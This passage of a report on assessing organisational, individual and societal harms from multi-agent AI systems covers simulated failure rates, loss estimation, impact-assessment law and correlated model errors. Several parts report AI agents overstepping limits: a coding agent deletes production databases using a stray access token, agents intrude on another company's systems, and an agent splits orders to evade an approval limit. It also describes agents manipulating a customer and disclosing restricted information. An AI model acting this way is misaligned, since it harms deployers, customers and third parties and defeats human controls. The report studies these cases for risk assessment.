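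| Six agents handle a discount that one manager likes but nobody has approved | Wrong information appeared during handovers in 96 of 150 runs, and later steps caught it in 60 | 38 of 150 runs ended with a wrong email to the customer |
| An assistant asks a specialist agent a question for an employee | The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs | The assistant passed it on in 70 |
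| An agent chooses who will review a faulty contract | In 149 of 240 runs, it bypassed the only reviewer with access to company policy | 6 of 240 runs completed the full cascade through approval |

The compensation workflow is close to the kind of case that component-by-component FMEA misses. In one run, earlier payments had already reached the $40 cap. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10, and the service recovery agent then paid $15. Both payments were under the $20 limit for each agent, so checking either agent's limit would have found nothing wrong. The agents were partly at fault because the cap was in the staff handbook, but no software enforced it.

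In the discount workflow, later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases (62.5%), including 35 caught when a sales agent decided whether to send the email. In the assistant workflow, only 3 of the 73 disclosures were stopped before they reached the employee. The specialist could have asked who wanted the information and what that person could see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs, and the assistant mostly just relayed the answer.

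A catch rate borrowed from another workflow is of little use for estimating how many of the hiring panel's 1,200 wrongful rejections would go out. The estimate is 450 with the discount workflow's rate and about 1,150 with the assistant workflow's.

The 38 wrong emails were counted separately, so they don't equal 96 minus 60. The 6 full cascades are out of all 240 contract runs, so dividing 6 by 149 would not give the share of misrouted contracts that got through. In the other 234 runs, a reviewer fully identified the decisive fault, the summary still contained some warning, or the approval agent stopped the contract anyway. The researchers don't report a terminal-harm rate for this workflow.

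Intercepting one failure can cause others. When the researchers removed the time pressure from the discount workflow, wrong emails fell from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, but unsent emails rose from 9 to 17 and correct emails fell from 12 to 8. A different change, which had the agents use the less committal version when two records disagreed, also reduced wrong emails to 5 but raised correct ones to 16. An assessor who counted only wrong emails would think the two changes worked equally well.

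No model was the safest for all five risks, so choosing another model wouldn't have solved the problem either. GPT-5.6 Terra sent the fewest contracts to the wrong reviewer, at 17%, but disclosed restricted information in two thirds of its runs.

Changing the workflow was more promising. The researchers had AI agents diagnose the failures and rewrite parts of each workflow, for example by making the software check every payment against the customer's total. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times with one model. The original failures occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. The other four workflows had none of the original failures, but 0 in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. Audits of the repaired workflows also produced 30 other findings. In the compensation workflow, for instance, after the finance agent rejected one agent's request, another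 agent could still pay it if the total stayed under the cap. Every contract in the contract test was faulty, so escalating was always correct, and the test could not show whether the repaired workflow would ever approve a sound one.

*EAIR*'s failure rates are a poor guide to how often real companies' agents fail. The workflows are small simulations, and several of them repeat a single case, such as one outage or one contract. The headline rates come from only 6 to 24 runs per model. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant workflow weak protections, for example by not telling the specialist what the employee was allowed to see. The result for that workflow also depends on how disclosures were detected. An LLM judge found disclosures in 70 runs, while a search for the exact restricted text found them in only 32, because the agents often paraphrased.

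"Terminal harm" is also a misleading term in a harm assessment. It means that a failure reached a final decision or crossed an external boundary, and the researchers didn't measure any injury after that. In some of the 70 runs, the employee learned a colleague's performance rating, but the simulation ended before the employee could use the information or the colleague could suffer from it. The hiring panel's event tree ends at a similar point, when 900 people have received emails. It doesn't cover how the emails affect them, which could depend on whether they have other offers.

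## Assessing harm to organisations

The event tree for the invented hiring panel ends with 900 suitable applicants a year receiving a rejection email. These rejections can also cost the employer money, for instance if some of the applicants sue. Organisations already record many such losses, so harm to them is usually the easiest kind to estimate.

### Six kinds of loss

An assessor can sort an organisation's losses into six categories:

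- Direct cost is money spent on things the organisation didn't need, or on putting the failure right.
- Disruption is work that stops, slows down or goes to the wrong place.
- Legal liability covers compensation and lawyers' fees.
- Regulatory action includes fines, investigations and orders to change or withdraw a system.
- Reputation is lost when customers, applicants or investors go elsewhere.
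- Loss of staff skill means that people can no longer do or check the work that agents took over.

The table applies these categories to Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases. The last column lists plausible consequences, which nobody has measured.

| Failure mode | Case | First loss | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A factory prepares to make ten times too many units | Direct cost | Disruption, disputes with suppliers |
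| Inter-agent communication failures | A false announcement causes a second blackout | Disruption, repairs | Liability, regulatory action, reputation |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents miss the same scheme | Direct cost | Regulatory action, reputation |
| Conformity bias | A consulting firm's launch plan ignores the best sales channels | Direct cost | Reputation with clients |
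| Deficient theory of mind | A shop orders games consoles for a 300% surge in demand while another agent raises the price by 250% | Direct cost of unsold stock | Disruption |
| Mixed motive dynamics | One agent splits orders to avoid another's approval limit | Direct cost of lost discounts | Disruption, reputation |

Loss of staff skill has no row because agents can cause it without failing. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents take over junior roles, an organisation may also lose its means of training experts. At the invented employer, recruiters who no longer screen applications themselves might become worse at spotting the panel's mistakes. If their catch rate fell from 25% to 10%, the employer would send 1,080 wrongful rejections instead of 900, even though the agents hadn't changed. The employer could check for this by having recruiters screen a sample of applications without the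 panel every few months.

### Two cases in more detail

In the factory case, where the forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, each later agent adds its own cost. The procurement agent pays extra for fast delivery of materials, the planning agent moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent books trucks and reserves warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has also signed transport contracts it can't fulfil.

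The forecast is too high by 94,500 units. Suppose the materials cost $30 a unit. If nobody notices the error until the materials arrive and the company can't return them, it loses about $2.8 million. If someone notices a day after the order and the suppliers accept a 10% cancellation fee, it loses about $280,000. If the procurement agent's software compares the forecast with last year's sales and stops the order, it loses almost nothing. The misreading is the same in all three cases, so the assessor needs to estimate how long such a mistake would go unnoticed.

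Disruption is easy to leave out of this sum because no supplier bills for it. The factory also loses the profit on what the reassigned workers would have made. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a traditional cyber insurance claim, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

No single large mistake causes the harm in the retail case. The inventory agent aims to keep products available, so it orders three months' worth of stock. The cash-flow agent aims to keep money out of unsold stock, so it delays the orders. The inventory agent responds by marking every order "critical". The cash-flow agent then sets an approval limit, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 to stay under it. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between running out of stock and having too much.

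Suppose a $120,000 order would have earned an 8% discount (these figures are invented too). The agent splits it into 13 purchases, so the company misses out on $9,600, or about $740 per purchase. A manager who looked at any one purchase would see nothing unusual. If this happens every week, the company loses about $500,000 a year. Both agents still meet their targets, which is why Reid and colleagues suggest logging the profitability of the whole system alongside each agent's own measure.

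### Estimating loss from frequency and size

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method from information security for estimating losses. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst estimates how often a loss event will happen in a year and how much each one will cost.

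To estimate the frequency of loss events, the analyst can multiply the expected number of threat events by the probability that each becomes a loss event. FAIR calls this probability "susceptibility", which is confusing here because the panel is also susceptible to conformity bias. At the invented employer, FAIR's susceptibility would be 75%, the share of wrong verdicts that get past the recruiter, whereas the panel's susceptibility to conformity bias is the 3% measured in testing.

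To estimate the size of a loss, the analyst adds the primary loss, which follows directly from the event, to any secondary loss, which arises when other people react to the event. FAIR divides both into lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage and lost competitive advantage. These overlap heavily with the six categories above, but FAIR has no separate category for loss of staff skill.

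Analysts rarely know any of these numbers exactly. Under a standard for FAIR analysis from The Open Group, a technology consortium, they give a range that they are 90% confident contains the true value. To test their confidence, they imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the value falls in their range and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel should widen the range.

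A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. For each simulated year, it draws a number of events and a cost for each, then adds up the costs. After thousands of simulated years, the analyst can calculate the average annual loss and the share of years in which losses exceed a given amount. Plotting that share against the amount gives a loss exceedance curve.

### The invented employer's expected loss

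Suppose that 2% of the 900 wrongly rejected applicants make a claim, and that each claim costs the employer $15,000. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a much larger legal or regulatory action, costing $5 million. All these figures are invented. The expected loss is:

- claims: 900 × 0.02 × $15,000 = $270,000
- large action: 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000
- total: $370,000 a year, or about $411 for each person wrongly rejected

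This leaves out the primary loss, such as the cost of hiring someone less suitable, and covers only claims and one kind of action.

The $370,000 is an average, and most years would look different. If each applicant decides independently whether to claim, the chances of exceeding various amounts are roughly as follows:

| Loss in one year (invented example) | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 86% |
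| $300,000 | 28% |
| $400,000 | 5% |
| $1 million | 2% |
| $5 million | 2% |

The employer would lose less than its average annual loss in about 11 years out of 12, but on average once in 50 years it would lose more than $5 million. A loss that large might bankrupt a small company, so its managers need to see the table as well as the average.

### Why rare, large losses matter so much

The large action happens in 2% of years but accounts for 27% of the expected loss. If its yearly chance were 5%, it would contribute $250,000 to the expected loss, almost as much as all the ordinary claims. The employer is unlikely to be able to tell from its own records whether the chance is 2% or 5%, because ten years without such an action would be 82% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second.

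Ordinary claims can also vary more than a single figure suggests. Where losses have a "fat tail", meaning that a few are very large, The Open Group recommends a log-normal distribution. Suppose half of the claims cost less than $15,000 but one in ten costs more than $100,000. The average claim under a log-normal distribution is:

average = median × e^(σ²/2)

The spread, σ, is about 1.48 here, so the average claim costs about $45,000, three times the median. The 18 expected claims would then cost about $810,000 a year instead of $270,000, and the largest tenth of claims would account for nearly 60% of the total. The legal department could correctly tell an assessor that a typical claim costs $15,000, but an assessor who multiplied that figure by 18 would underestimate the annual loss by two thirds.

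Claims may also arrive together, because if one applicant wins, a lawyer may look for the others. The Open Group's standard, however, assumes that the risk factors are independent. Suppose nobody claims in nine years out of ten, and 20% of the 900 claim in the tenth. The average is still 18 claims a year, but the employer pays $2.7 million in the bad year. Failures that share a cause can cluster in the same way, since every agent built on one model can go wrong in the same week.

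### Why $411 is not the harm to an applicant

Of the 900 people wrongly rejected, 882 never make a claim. They cost the employer nothing in the first part of the calculation, although each has lost an interview. The $411 therefore depends heavily on how many people find out what happened and can afford to make a claim.

If only 1% claimed, the expected loss would fall to $235,000, or $261 per person, without any applicant being better off. The employer could reduce claims in this way by making its use of AI harder to notice. If it told applicants about the panel and how to appeal, claims might rise, but some people would get their interviews back. A manager who measured harm by the $411 per person would therefore prefer hiding the use of AI to telling applicants about it.

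Experts quoted in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* suggest that AI hiring tools have led to little litigation partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them.

FAIR isn't designed to measure the applicants' losses. The Open Group tells analysts to count secondary losses only as losses to the organisation, and to leave out the impact on the people whose reactions cause them. It also treats a loss that nobody has observed as only a threat event, so a wrongful rejection that the employer never discovers might not appear as a loss. This is reasonable for a company's budget, but the assessor needs to estimate the applicants' losses separately.

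### Losses at other organisations

A deployer's accounts also leave out other organisations' losses, unless the deployer has to pay for them. In the factory case, a supplier might hire extra workers for an order that the factory then cancels, and a haulier might turn away other customers. Neither loss appears in the factory's $2.8 million.

In April 2026, a single coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The most recent surviving backup was three months old. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that the agent was trying to fix a credential problem and used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, so an assessment of its agent should also have included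 what those businesses would lose if their records disappeared.

The harmed organisation may not be a customer of the company that deployed the AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. The company alleges that this cost it $25 million in sales during 2024, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

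The assessor should give each affected organisation its own line and avoid counting compensation twice. Suppose a weak plan from the invented marketing panel costs a client $200,000, and the consulting firm refunds $50,000. The firm has then lost $50,000 and the client $150,000, so the total loss is still $200,000.

### What courts have decided

Courts have so far decided few cases about losses caused by AI agents, and the clearest rulings concern simpler systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer C$812.02 (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search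 summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

In the case closest to the hiring panel, a US judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells recruitment software, must face claims that its AI unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. CNA reports that one claim concerns "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the claims and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated, but the ruling shows that a supplier may face a lawsuit as well as the employer.

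The law is less clear when an agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Negligence claims would probably depend on whether the company running the agent took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that foreseeability may be easier to argue if such incidents become common. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and law firms said no court had yet considered how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion. On August 5, an appeals court found that Amazon's claim against Perplexity under that law was unlikely to succeed, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users.

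A deployer may also be unable to pass the loss to its supplier. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The same article covers a US Senate bill, announced on October 1, that would expose builders and deployers to civil and criminal liability for hacking by their agents.

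### What insurers will cover

Insurers are responding to AI in different ways. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By contrast, Claims Journal found that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI.

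Cyber insurance may not cover an agent's mistake. Many policies are written for cases where somebody gained unauthorised access, but the PocketOS agent used valid credentials. When an agent attacks another company, the victim's policy may well pay, since typical wordings cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) warns that the operator's own cyber policy won't automatically cover its liability to the victim.

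A policy that covers AI may still pay only part of the loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million of cover that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. If that limit applied to the invented employer's $5 million action, and the policy covered nothing else, insurance would reduce the employer's expected loss from $370,000 to $360,000 before counting the premium.

Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model. Some insurers therefore exclude such events. An employer whose panel fails at the same time as many others might not be covered, so it should check for this exclusion before subtracting any insurance payout from its estimate.

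## Assessing harm to individuals

Insurance might reimburse the hypothetical employer for a lawsuit, but it would not help applicants who never learn that the panel made a mistake. An assessor has to estimate what each of these applicants loses, how many are affected, and whether anyone can remedy the loss. The assessor should also find out who they are.

### What people can lose

The table links the main kinds of individual harm to the failure modes most likely to cause them. The cases are hypothetical.

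| Harm | Likely failure modes | Case | Would the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | Conformity bias, monoculture collapse, cascading reliability failures | A panel rejects a suitable applicant | Rarely, since right and wrong rejections look the same |
| Loss of privacy | Deficient theory of mind, inter-agent communication failures | One agent tells another about an employee's illness | Only if somebody mentions it |
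| Physical injury | Inter-agent communication failures, cascading reliability failures | A second blackout cuts the power to a patient's breathing machine | Yes, but not that agents caused it |
| Financial injury | Monoculture collapse, mixed motive dynamics | Five fraud-detection agents miss a scheme that empties a customer's account | Usually |
| Manipulation | Mixed motive dynamics | An agent uses a customer's worries to stop her cancelling a subscription | Often not |

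Wrongful denial means refusing someone a job, loan, benefit or treatment they should have had. The failure mode behind it can affect who is harmed. If the hiring panel's errors come from conformity, they might be spread widely, since an agent could make a confident mistake about any applicant. But if all four agents misread the same foreign certificate, everyone who holds that certificate is at risk.

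Agents can invade someone's privacy without sending anything outside the organisation. Reid and colleagues describe an HR agent that processes new staff and must coordinate with IT agents that set up access and finance agents that set up payroll. Suppose a new employee asks to start a month late because she is having cancer treatment. The payroll agent needs the new date, but the HR agent also passes on the reason, and people in the finance department read it. A filter that checks only messages leaving the organisation would miss this. The assessor should therefore list what the receiving agent needs at each handover and treat any other information passed on as a possible loss of privacy. The frequent disclosures in *EAIR*'s assistant workflow are a reason to test this.

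As with a rejection, the severity of an injury depends on the person. The same blackout could mean a cold evening for one household and a death in another. A customer with savings can wait three weeks for the bank to refund a fraudulent payment, but one without might miss the rent.

Manipulation is the hardest of these harms to count. Suppose a support agent notes that a customer has been lonely since her divorce, and a retention agent, whose target is to prevent cancellations, uses the note to tell her how much the other members would miss her. Both agents did their assigned tasks, and the company's records would show a satisfied customer who decided to stay. An assessor could read a sample of conversations in which customers decided to stay, or ask some of those customers a month later whether they regret it.

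### Scale, scope and irremediability

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover how companies should avoid harming people's rights. Under these principles, a company judges a harm's severity by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale means how serious the harm is for the person who suffers it, and scope means how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore those people to a position at least as good as they were in before.

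An assessor could easily overstate the scale of the hiring panel's mistakes. Suppose the invented employer interviews eight people for each job. Each of its 900 wrongly rejected applicants then lost roughly a one-in-eight chance of being hired, so the employer would probably have hired about 110 of them and rejected the other 790 or so after an interview. The assessor should describe the harm as 900 lost interviews and about 110 lost jobs.

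The employer could partly remedy a wrongful rejection by offering an interview for the next vacancy. That interview might be nearly as good as the original one for someone who applied last week, but it would do little for someone who has since moved to another city for a worse job.

A harm can be severe on one of these criteria alone. In the invented FMEA, an email sent to the wrong address had the lowest risk priority number. But suppose an applicant explains a career break by writing that she left a violent partner, and her rejection email, which includes her new home address, goes to an old account that he still reads. Although the scope is only one person, he could use the address to find and kill her.

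If a company can't address every harm at once, the Guiding Principles advise it to start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Likelihood still helps it choose between harms of similar severity. Multiplying likelihood by severity, by contrast, can rank a rare disaster for one person below a frequent nuisance.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines administrative decisions broadly, as those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Private employers don't have to complete the assessment, but they can use its questionnaire, which is public.

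The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording. For irremediability, departments choose one of four answers, from "reversible" to "irreversible". They also estimate whether the effects would be brief or last for months, years or indefinitely. For scale, they rate the possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, among other things. Another question covers the impact on people whom the system wrongfully includes or overlooks, so it suits the hiring panel very well.

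The questionnaire's closest question to scope is about the proportion of clients the department will use the system on. A system that handles every case gets the same answer whether there are 50 cases or 20,000, so an assessor who adopts the questionnaire should also record the number of people the system will be used on.

A system can score up to 169 points for risk, and the percentage determines one of four impact levels. If it scores at least 80% of the 77 points for mitigation, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III (high impact). The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II (moderate impact). The level affects what the department must do next, such as the type of peer review required and how much people must be involved in decisions.

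A serious weakness of the scoring is that Government of Canada guidance tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that never asked how long the effects would last could therefore get a lower risk score than one that found out they would last for years. An assessor should instead assume the worst plausible answer until somebody has checked.

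### The Council of Europe's method

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union.

HUDERIA is closer to the UN criteria than Canada's questionnaire is. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm. They begin by analysing the context in which people will use the system, and later write a plan for reducing the harms they find. Engaging with the people affected is a separate part of the method. HUDERIA is guidance, so the hypothetical employer could use it but wouldn't have to.

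### Who has to do an Article 27 assessment

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that deploy high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private entities that provide public services must assess all systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, except those for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the duty also applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to set prices or assess risks for life and health insurance.

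Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, but Article 27 doesn't cover ordinary private employers. The invented employer would need this assessment before launching the panel if it were a city council, but not if it were a chain of shoe shops.

Some private employers are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, connects public services with areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. Article 27's wording depends on what the organisation does and isn't limited to the systems that deliver the public service, so a private hospital that used the panel to screen nurses might need an assessment and should get legal advice.

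None of these organisations has to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For systems already in use by then, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. But public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems stay the same.

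It is unclear what counts as a significant change to a panel of agents. Reid and colleagues treat even a new prompt as effectively creating a different agent, so replacing the base model seems significant. A deployer could still argue that the design is the same because four agents still read applications and vote.

An Article 27 assessment has six parts. A council with the hiring panel would have to:

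- describe the recruitment process in which it will use the panel
- state how long and how often it will use the panel
- identify the groups of people whom the panel is likely to affect
- set out the specific harms that those groups could suffer
- describe how people will oversee the panel
- explain what it will do if the harms occur, including how applicants can complain

The council would then send the results to the authority that supervises AI products on the market. Article 27 doesn't prescribe a way to judge severity, so the UN criteria would be useful for the fourth part. The council could also rely on an existing assessment of a similar case, including one by the company that supplied the panel. This would save work, but the supplier probably wouldn't know who applies to the council.

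A private employer not covered by Article 27 may still need a data protection impact assessment under other EU law. It could also do a voluntary assessment using the same six parts or ISO/IEC 42005.

### Finding out who bears the errors

Article 27's requirement to identify groups matters because harm can fall very unevenly. Suppose 4,000 of the invented employer's 20,000 applicants have had a career break, and they receive 70% of the 900 wrongful rejections.

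| Applicants (invented) | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 4,000 | 630 | 15.8% |
| Without a career break | 16,000 | 270 | 1.7% |
| All applicants | 20,000 | 900 | 4.5% |

Applicants with a career break are about nine times as likely to be wrongly rejected as those without one. The overall rate of 4.5% describes neither group well, and an employer that tracked only this rate could easily focus on reducing errors for the wrong group. For example, halving the errors for applicants without a career break would reduce total wrongful rejections by 15%, from 900 to 765, but it would not help applicants with a career break, who receive most of the wrongful rejections.

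The rates are higher if the assessor counts only applicants who were suitable for an interview. If a quarter of each group were suitable, the panel and the recruiter would wrongly reject 630 of the 1,000 suitable applicants with a career break (63%), compared with 270 of the 4,000 suitable applicants without one (about 7%).

The employer's test of 400 applications could have revealed this. If 80 of the applicants had a career break and the panel wrongly rejected 8 of them, the wrongful rejection rate in the test would be 10% for this group (95% Wilson interval 5% to 19%). If the panel wrongly rejected 4 of the other 320, the rate for them would be 1.3% (0.5% to 3.2%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

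A test of this size would be much less informative about a smaller group. If only 8 of the 400 applicants were blind and the panel made no mistakes about them, their true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 31%. The assessor would have to add more applications from blind people to the test, but still calculate the overall rate from the original random sample.

The assessor must also choose which groups to compare. Career breaks are visible in an application, but they may be a proxy for illness, disability or caring for a child, which are not. The applicants suing Workday make a similar claim about gaps in employment. To check for disability directly, the employer would need sensitive personal data. The European Union now allows, but does not require, deployers of high-risk AI to use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, if it is strictly necessary and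 other data wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

Even these rates count each rejection separately. Someone may apply to several employers that use the same model and be refused an interview by all of them, which can also harm society.

### Involving the people affected

An assessor can't count career breaks until somebody thinks of them, and applicants who have had one might do so sooner than the employer's engineers. These applicants could also point out that the application form has no space to explain a gap, so the agents receive only dates that look unreliable.

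*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, makes a more general case for participation. It argues that assessors construct "impacts" when they choose what to measure, and that these measurements can differ from the harms people experience. If only the developer and deployer choose, they may measure whatever is convenient. For the hiring panel, that is the rate of wrongful rejections. Applicants might care just as much about never getting a reason, or about having to disclose an illness to explain an employment gap.

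The employer should therefore consult applicants and carers before it decides what to test. It could pay a few recent applicants, including some it rejected, to attend a workshop, and ask a carers' organisation to comment on the form. They can identify harms and groups that the test should cover, but they can't tell the employer how often the panel fails, and people with time for a workshop may differ from those the panel harms most.

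The compulsory assessments give little weight to consultation. Canadian departments report whether they have consulted outsiders such as clients, trade unions and Indigenous organisations, but this is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department with no points for consultation could still score 67 out of 77, or 87%, and get the full deduction. Article 27 doesn't mention consulting anyone. The European Commission text of Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

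### Do impact assessments become paperwork?

A sceptic might object that staff will fill in these forms to get approval for a system that managers have already chosen. The rules give this objection some support. Article 27 requires deployers to describe possible harms, but not to abandon a system if the harms are severe. The 2026 amendments let them include relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which avoids duplicated work but also makes it easier to submit an assessment without thinking about the system again.

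Deployers may also lack the skills to do an assessment well. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025) says that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, this finding is based on 38 interviews in five countries. That is too few interviews to show how common the problem is, but they covered employment and other sensitive areas.

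The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like Canada's can create risks of their own when people misread them or make mistakes. It gives the example of tools that oversimplify legal ideas about fairness. A manager who saw only "moderate impact" might not ask which applicants the panel rejects.

An assessment can be useful to people outside the organisation, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Canadian departments must publish their final results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand systems that influence his clients' cases, including whether they can work legally. The EU amendments allow bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights to request documents through the authority that supervises AI products. An equality body investigating the council's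 panel could ask for its assessment.

The lawyer's experience is evidence that people use published assessments, but not that any department changed its plans because of one. Comparing versions of the same assessment would provide better evidence of that. Canadian departments complete an assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, so a comparison could reveal which safeguards they added in between. But the published results are from the second version, so the comparison is difficult for outsiders to make.

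The objection is therefore most convincing when nobody outside the organisation reads the assessment and no result would change the decision. The hypothetical employer could avoid both problems by publishing the rate for each group and deciding before the test which results would stop the launch. If its managers had agreed not to launch the panel while any group's rate was more than twice the overall rate, the 15.8% rate for applicants with a career break would have ruled out a launch.

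## Assessing harm to society

The hypothetical employer's rates of wrongful rejection for each group of applicants don't show whether the people it rejected found work elsewhere. If other employers reject the same people for the same reason, they may be unable to find any job in their field, and no single employer's records would show this. An assessor therefore can't measure harm to society just by adding up the harms each organisation records.

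Separate deployments can combine to cause harm in several ways:

- Shared models: organisations that use the same model, or similar ones, can make the same mistakes about the same people.
- Coupled markets: one company's agents react to the prices and orders of another's, and the reactions can build on each other.
- Common infrastructure: many agents depend on the same tools, payment systems or model provider, so one fault can reach them all.
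- Loss of trust: after the false announcement in the hypothetical power cut, residents may ignore the next alert, even if it is true and comes from a different utility.

### Three employers and the same 20,000 applicants

Suppose the same 20,000 people apply to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 4.5% of them. That is 900 wrongful rejections per employer and 2,700 in total. If the employers' mistakes are independent, about 2 people are wrongly rejected by all three (20,000 × 0.045³). If the employers use the same panel and it makes identical mistakes, the same 900 people are wrongly rejected by all three.

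The figure of 2 is probably too low even for employers with unrelated models, because it treats all 20,000 people as equally at risk, when only suitable applicants can be wrongly rejected. If the same 5,000 people are suitable for all three jobs, each employer wrongly rejects 18% of them, and all three reject about 29 (5,000 × 0.18³). The number rises again if every employer follows the pattern found earlier and wrongly rejects 63% of the 1,000 suitable applicants with a career break and about 7% of the other 4,000.

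| How the employers' mistakes are related (invented example) | People wrongly rejected by all three |
|---|---|
| Independent, with all 20,000 equally at risk | 2 |
| Independent, with only the 5,000 suitable applicants at risk | 29 |
| Independent within each group, but all three employers are harsher on career breaks | 251 |
| Identical | 900 |

Using different models therefore does little for people with career breaks if all the models treat a gap in employment as a bad sign.

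The difference between 2 and 900 also overstates how many more people identical mistakes leave without a job. If each employer hires one in eight of the people it interviews, a suitable applicant with three interviews has a 33% chance of at least one offer. Missing one interview lowers the chance to 23%, and missing all three lowers it to zero. Independent mistakes would leave about 260 more people without an offer than no mistakes would, and identical mistakes about 300 more. The main difference is that identical mistakes leave 900 people with no chance of an offer, and a fourth employer may reject them too. The assessor should record this overlap under society but not count the 900 rejections there a second time.

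### Evidence that models fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it for individuals as follows:

homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

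Independent mistakes would produce a value of 1 on average. If three employers made identical mistakes, the value would be 0.045 / 0.045³, or about 494.

To test whether sharing training data raises this score, Bommasani and colleagues trained several models to make different predictions about the same people. With US census data, for example, the models predicted whether someone had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty threshold. The models were trained either on the same examples or on separate ones from the same source. Sharing examples generally produced more homogenisation, but the error rates were almost the same, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

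Homogenisation in the census data was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores stayed close to 1. An employer that finds no difference between groups could therefore still be rejecting some people whom every other employer also rejects.

Sharing a model had mixed results. Image classifiers built on the same large model, CLIP, were less homogeneous than ones trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For text, the result depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model. All these experiments used existing datasets and models much older than today's LLMs, so they are weak evidence about the size of the problem in hiring.

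The experiments in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* are closer to the invented panel. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models from a group of 71 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to "over 350" models, but it comes from the group of 71.

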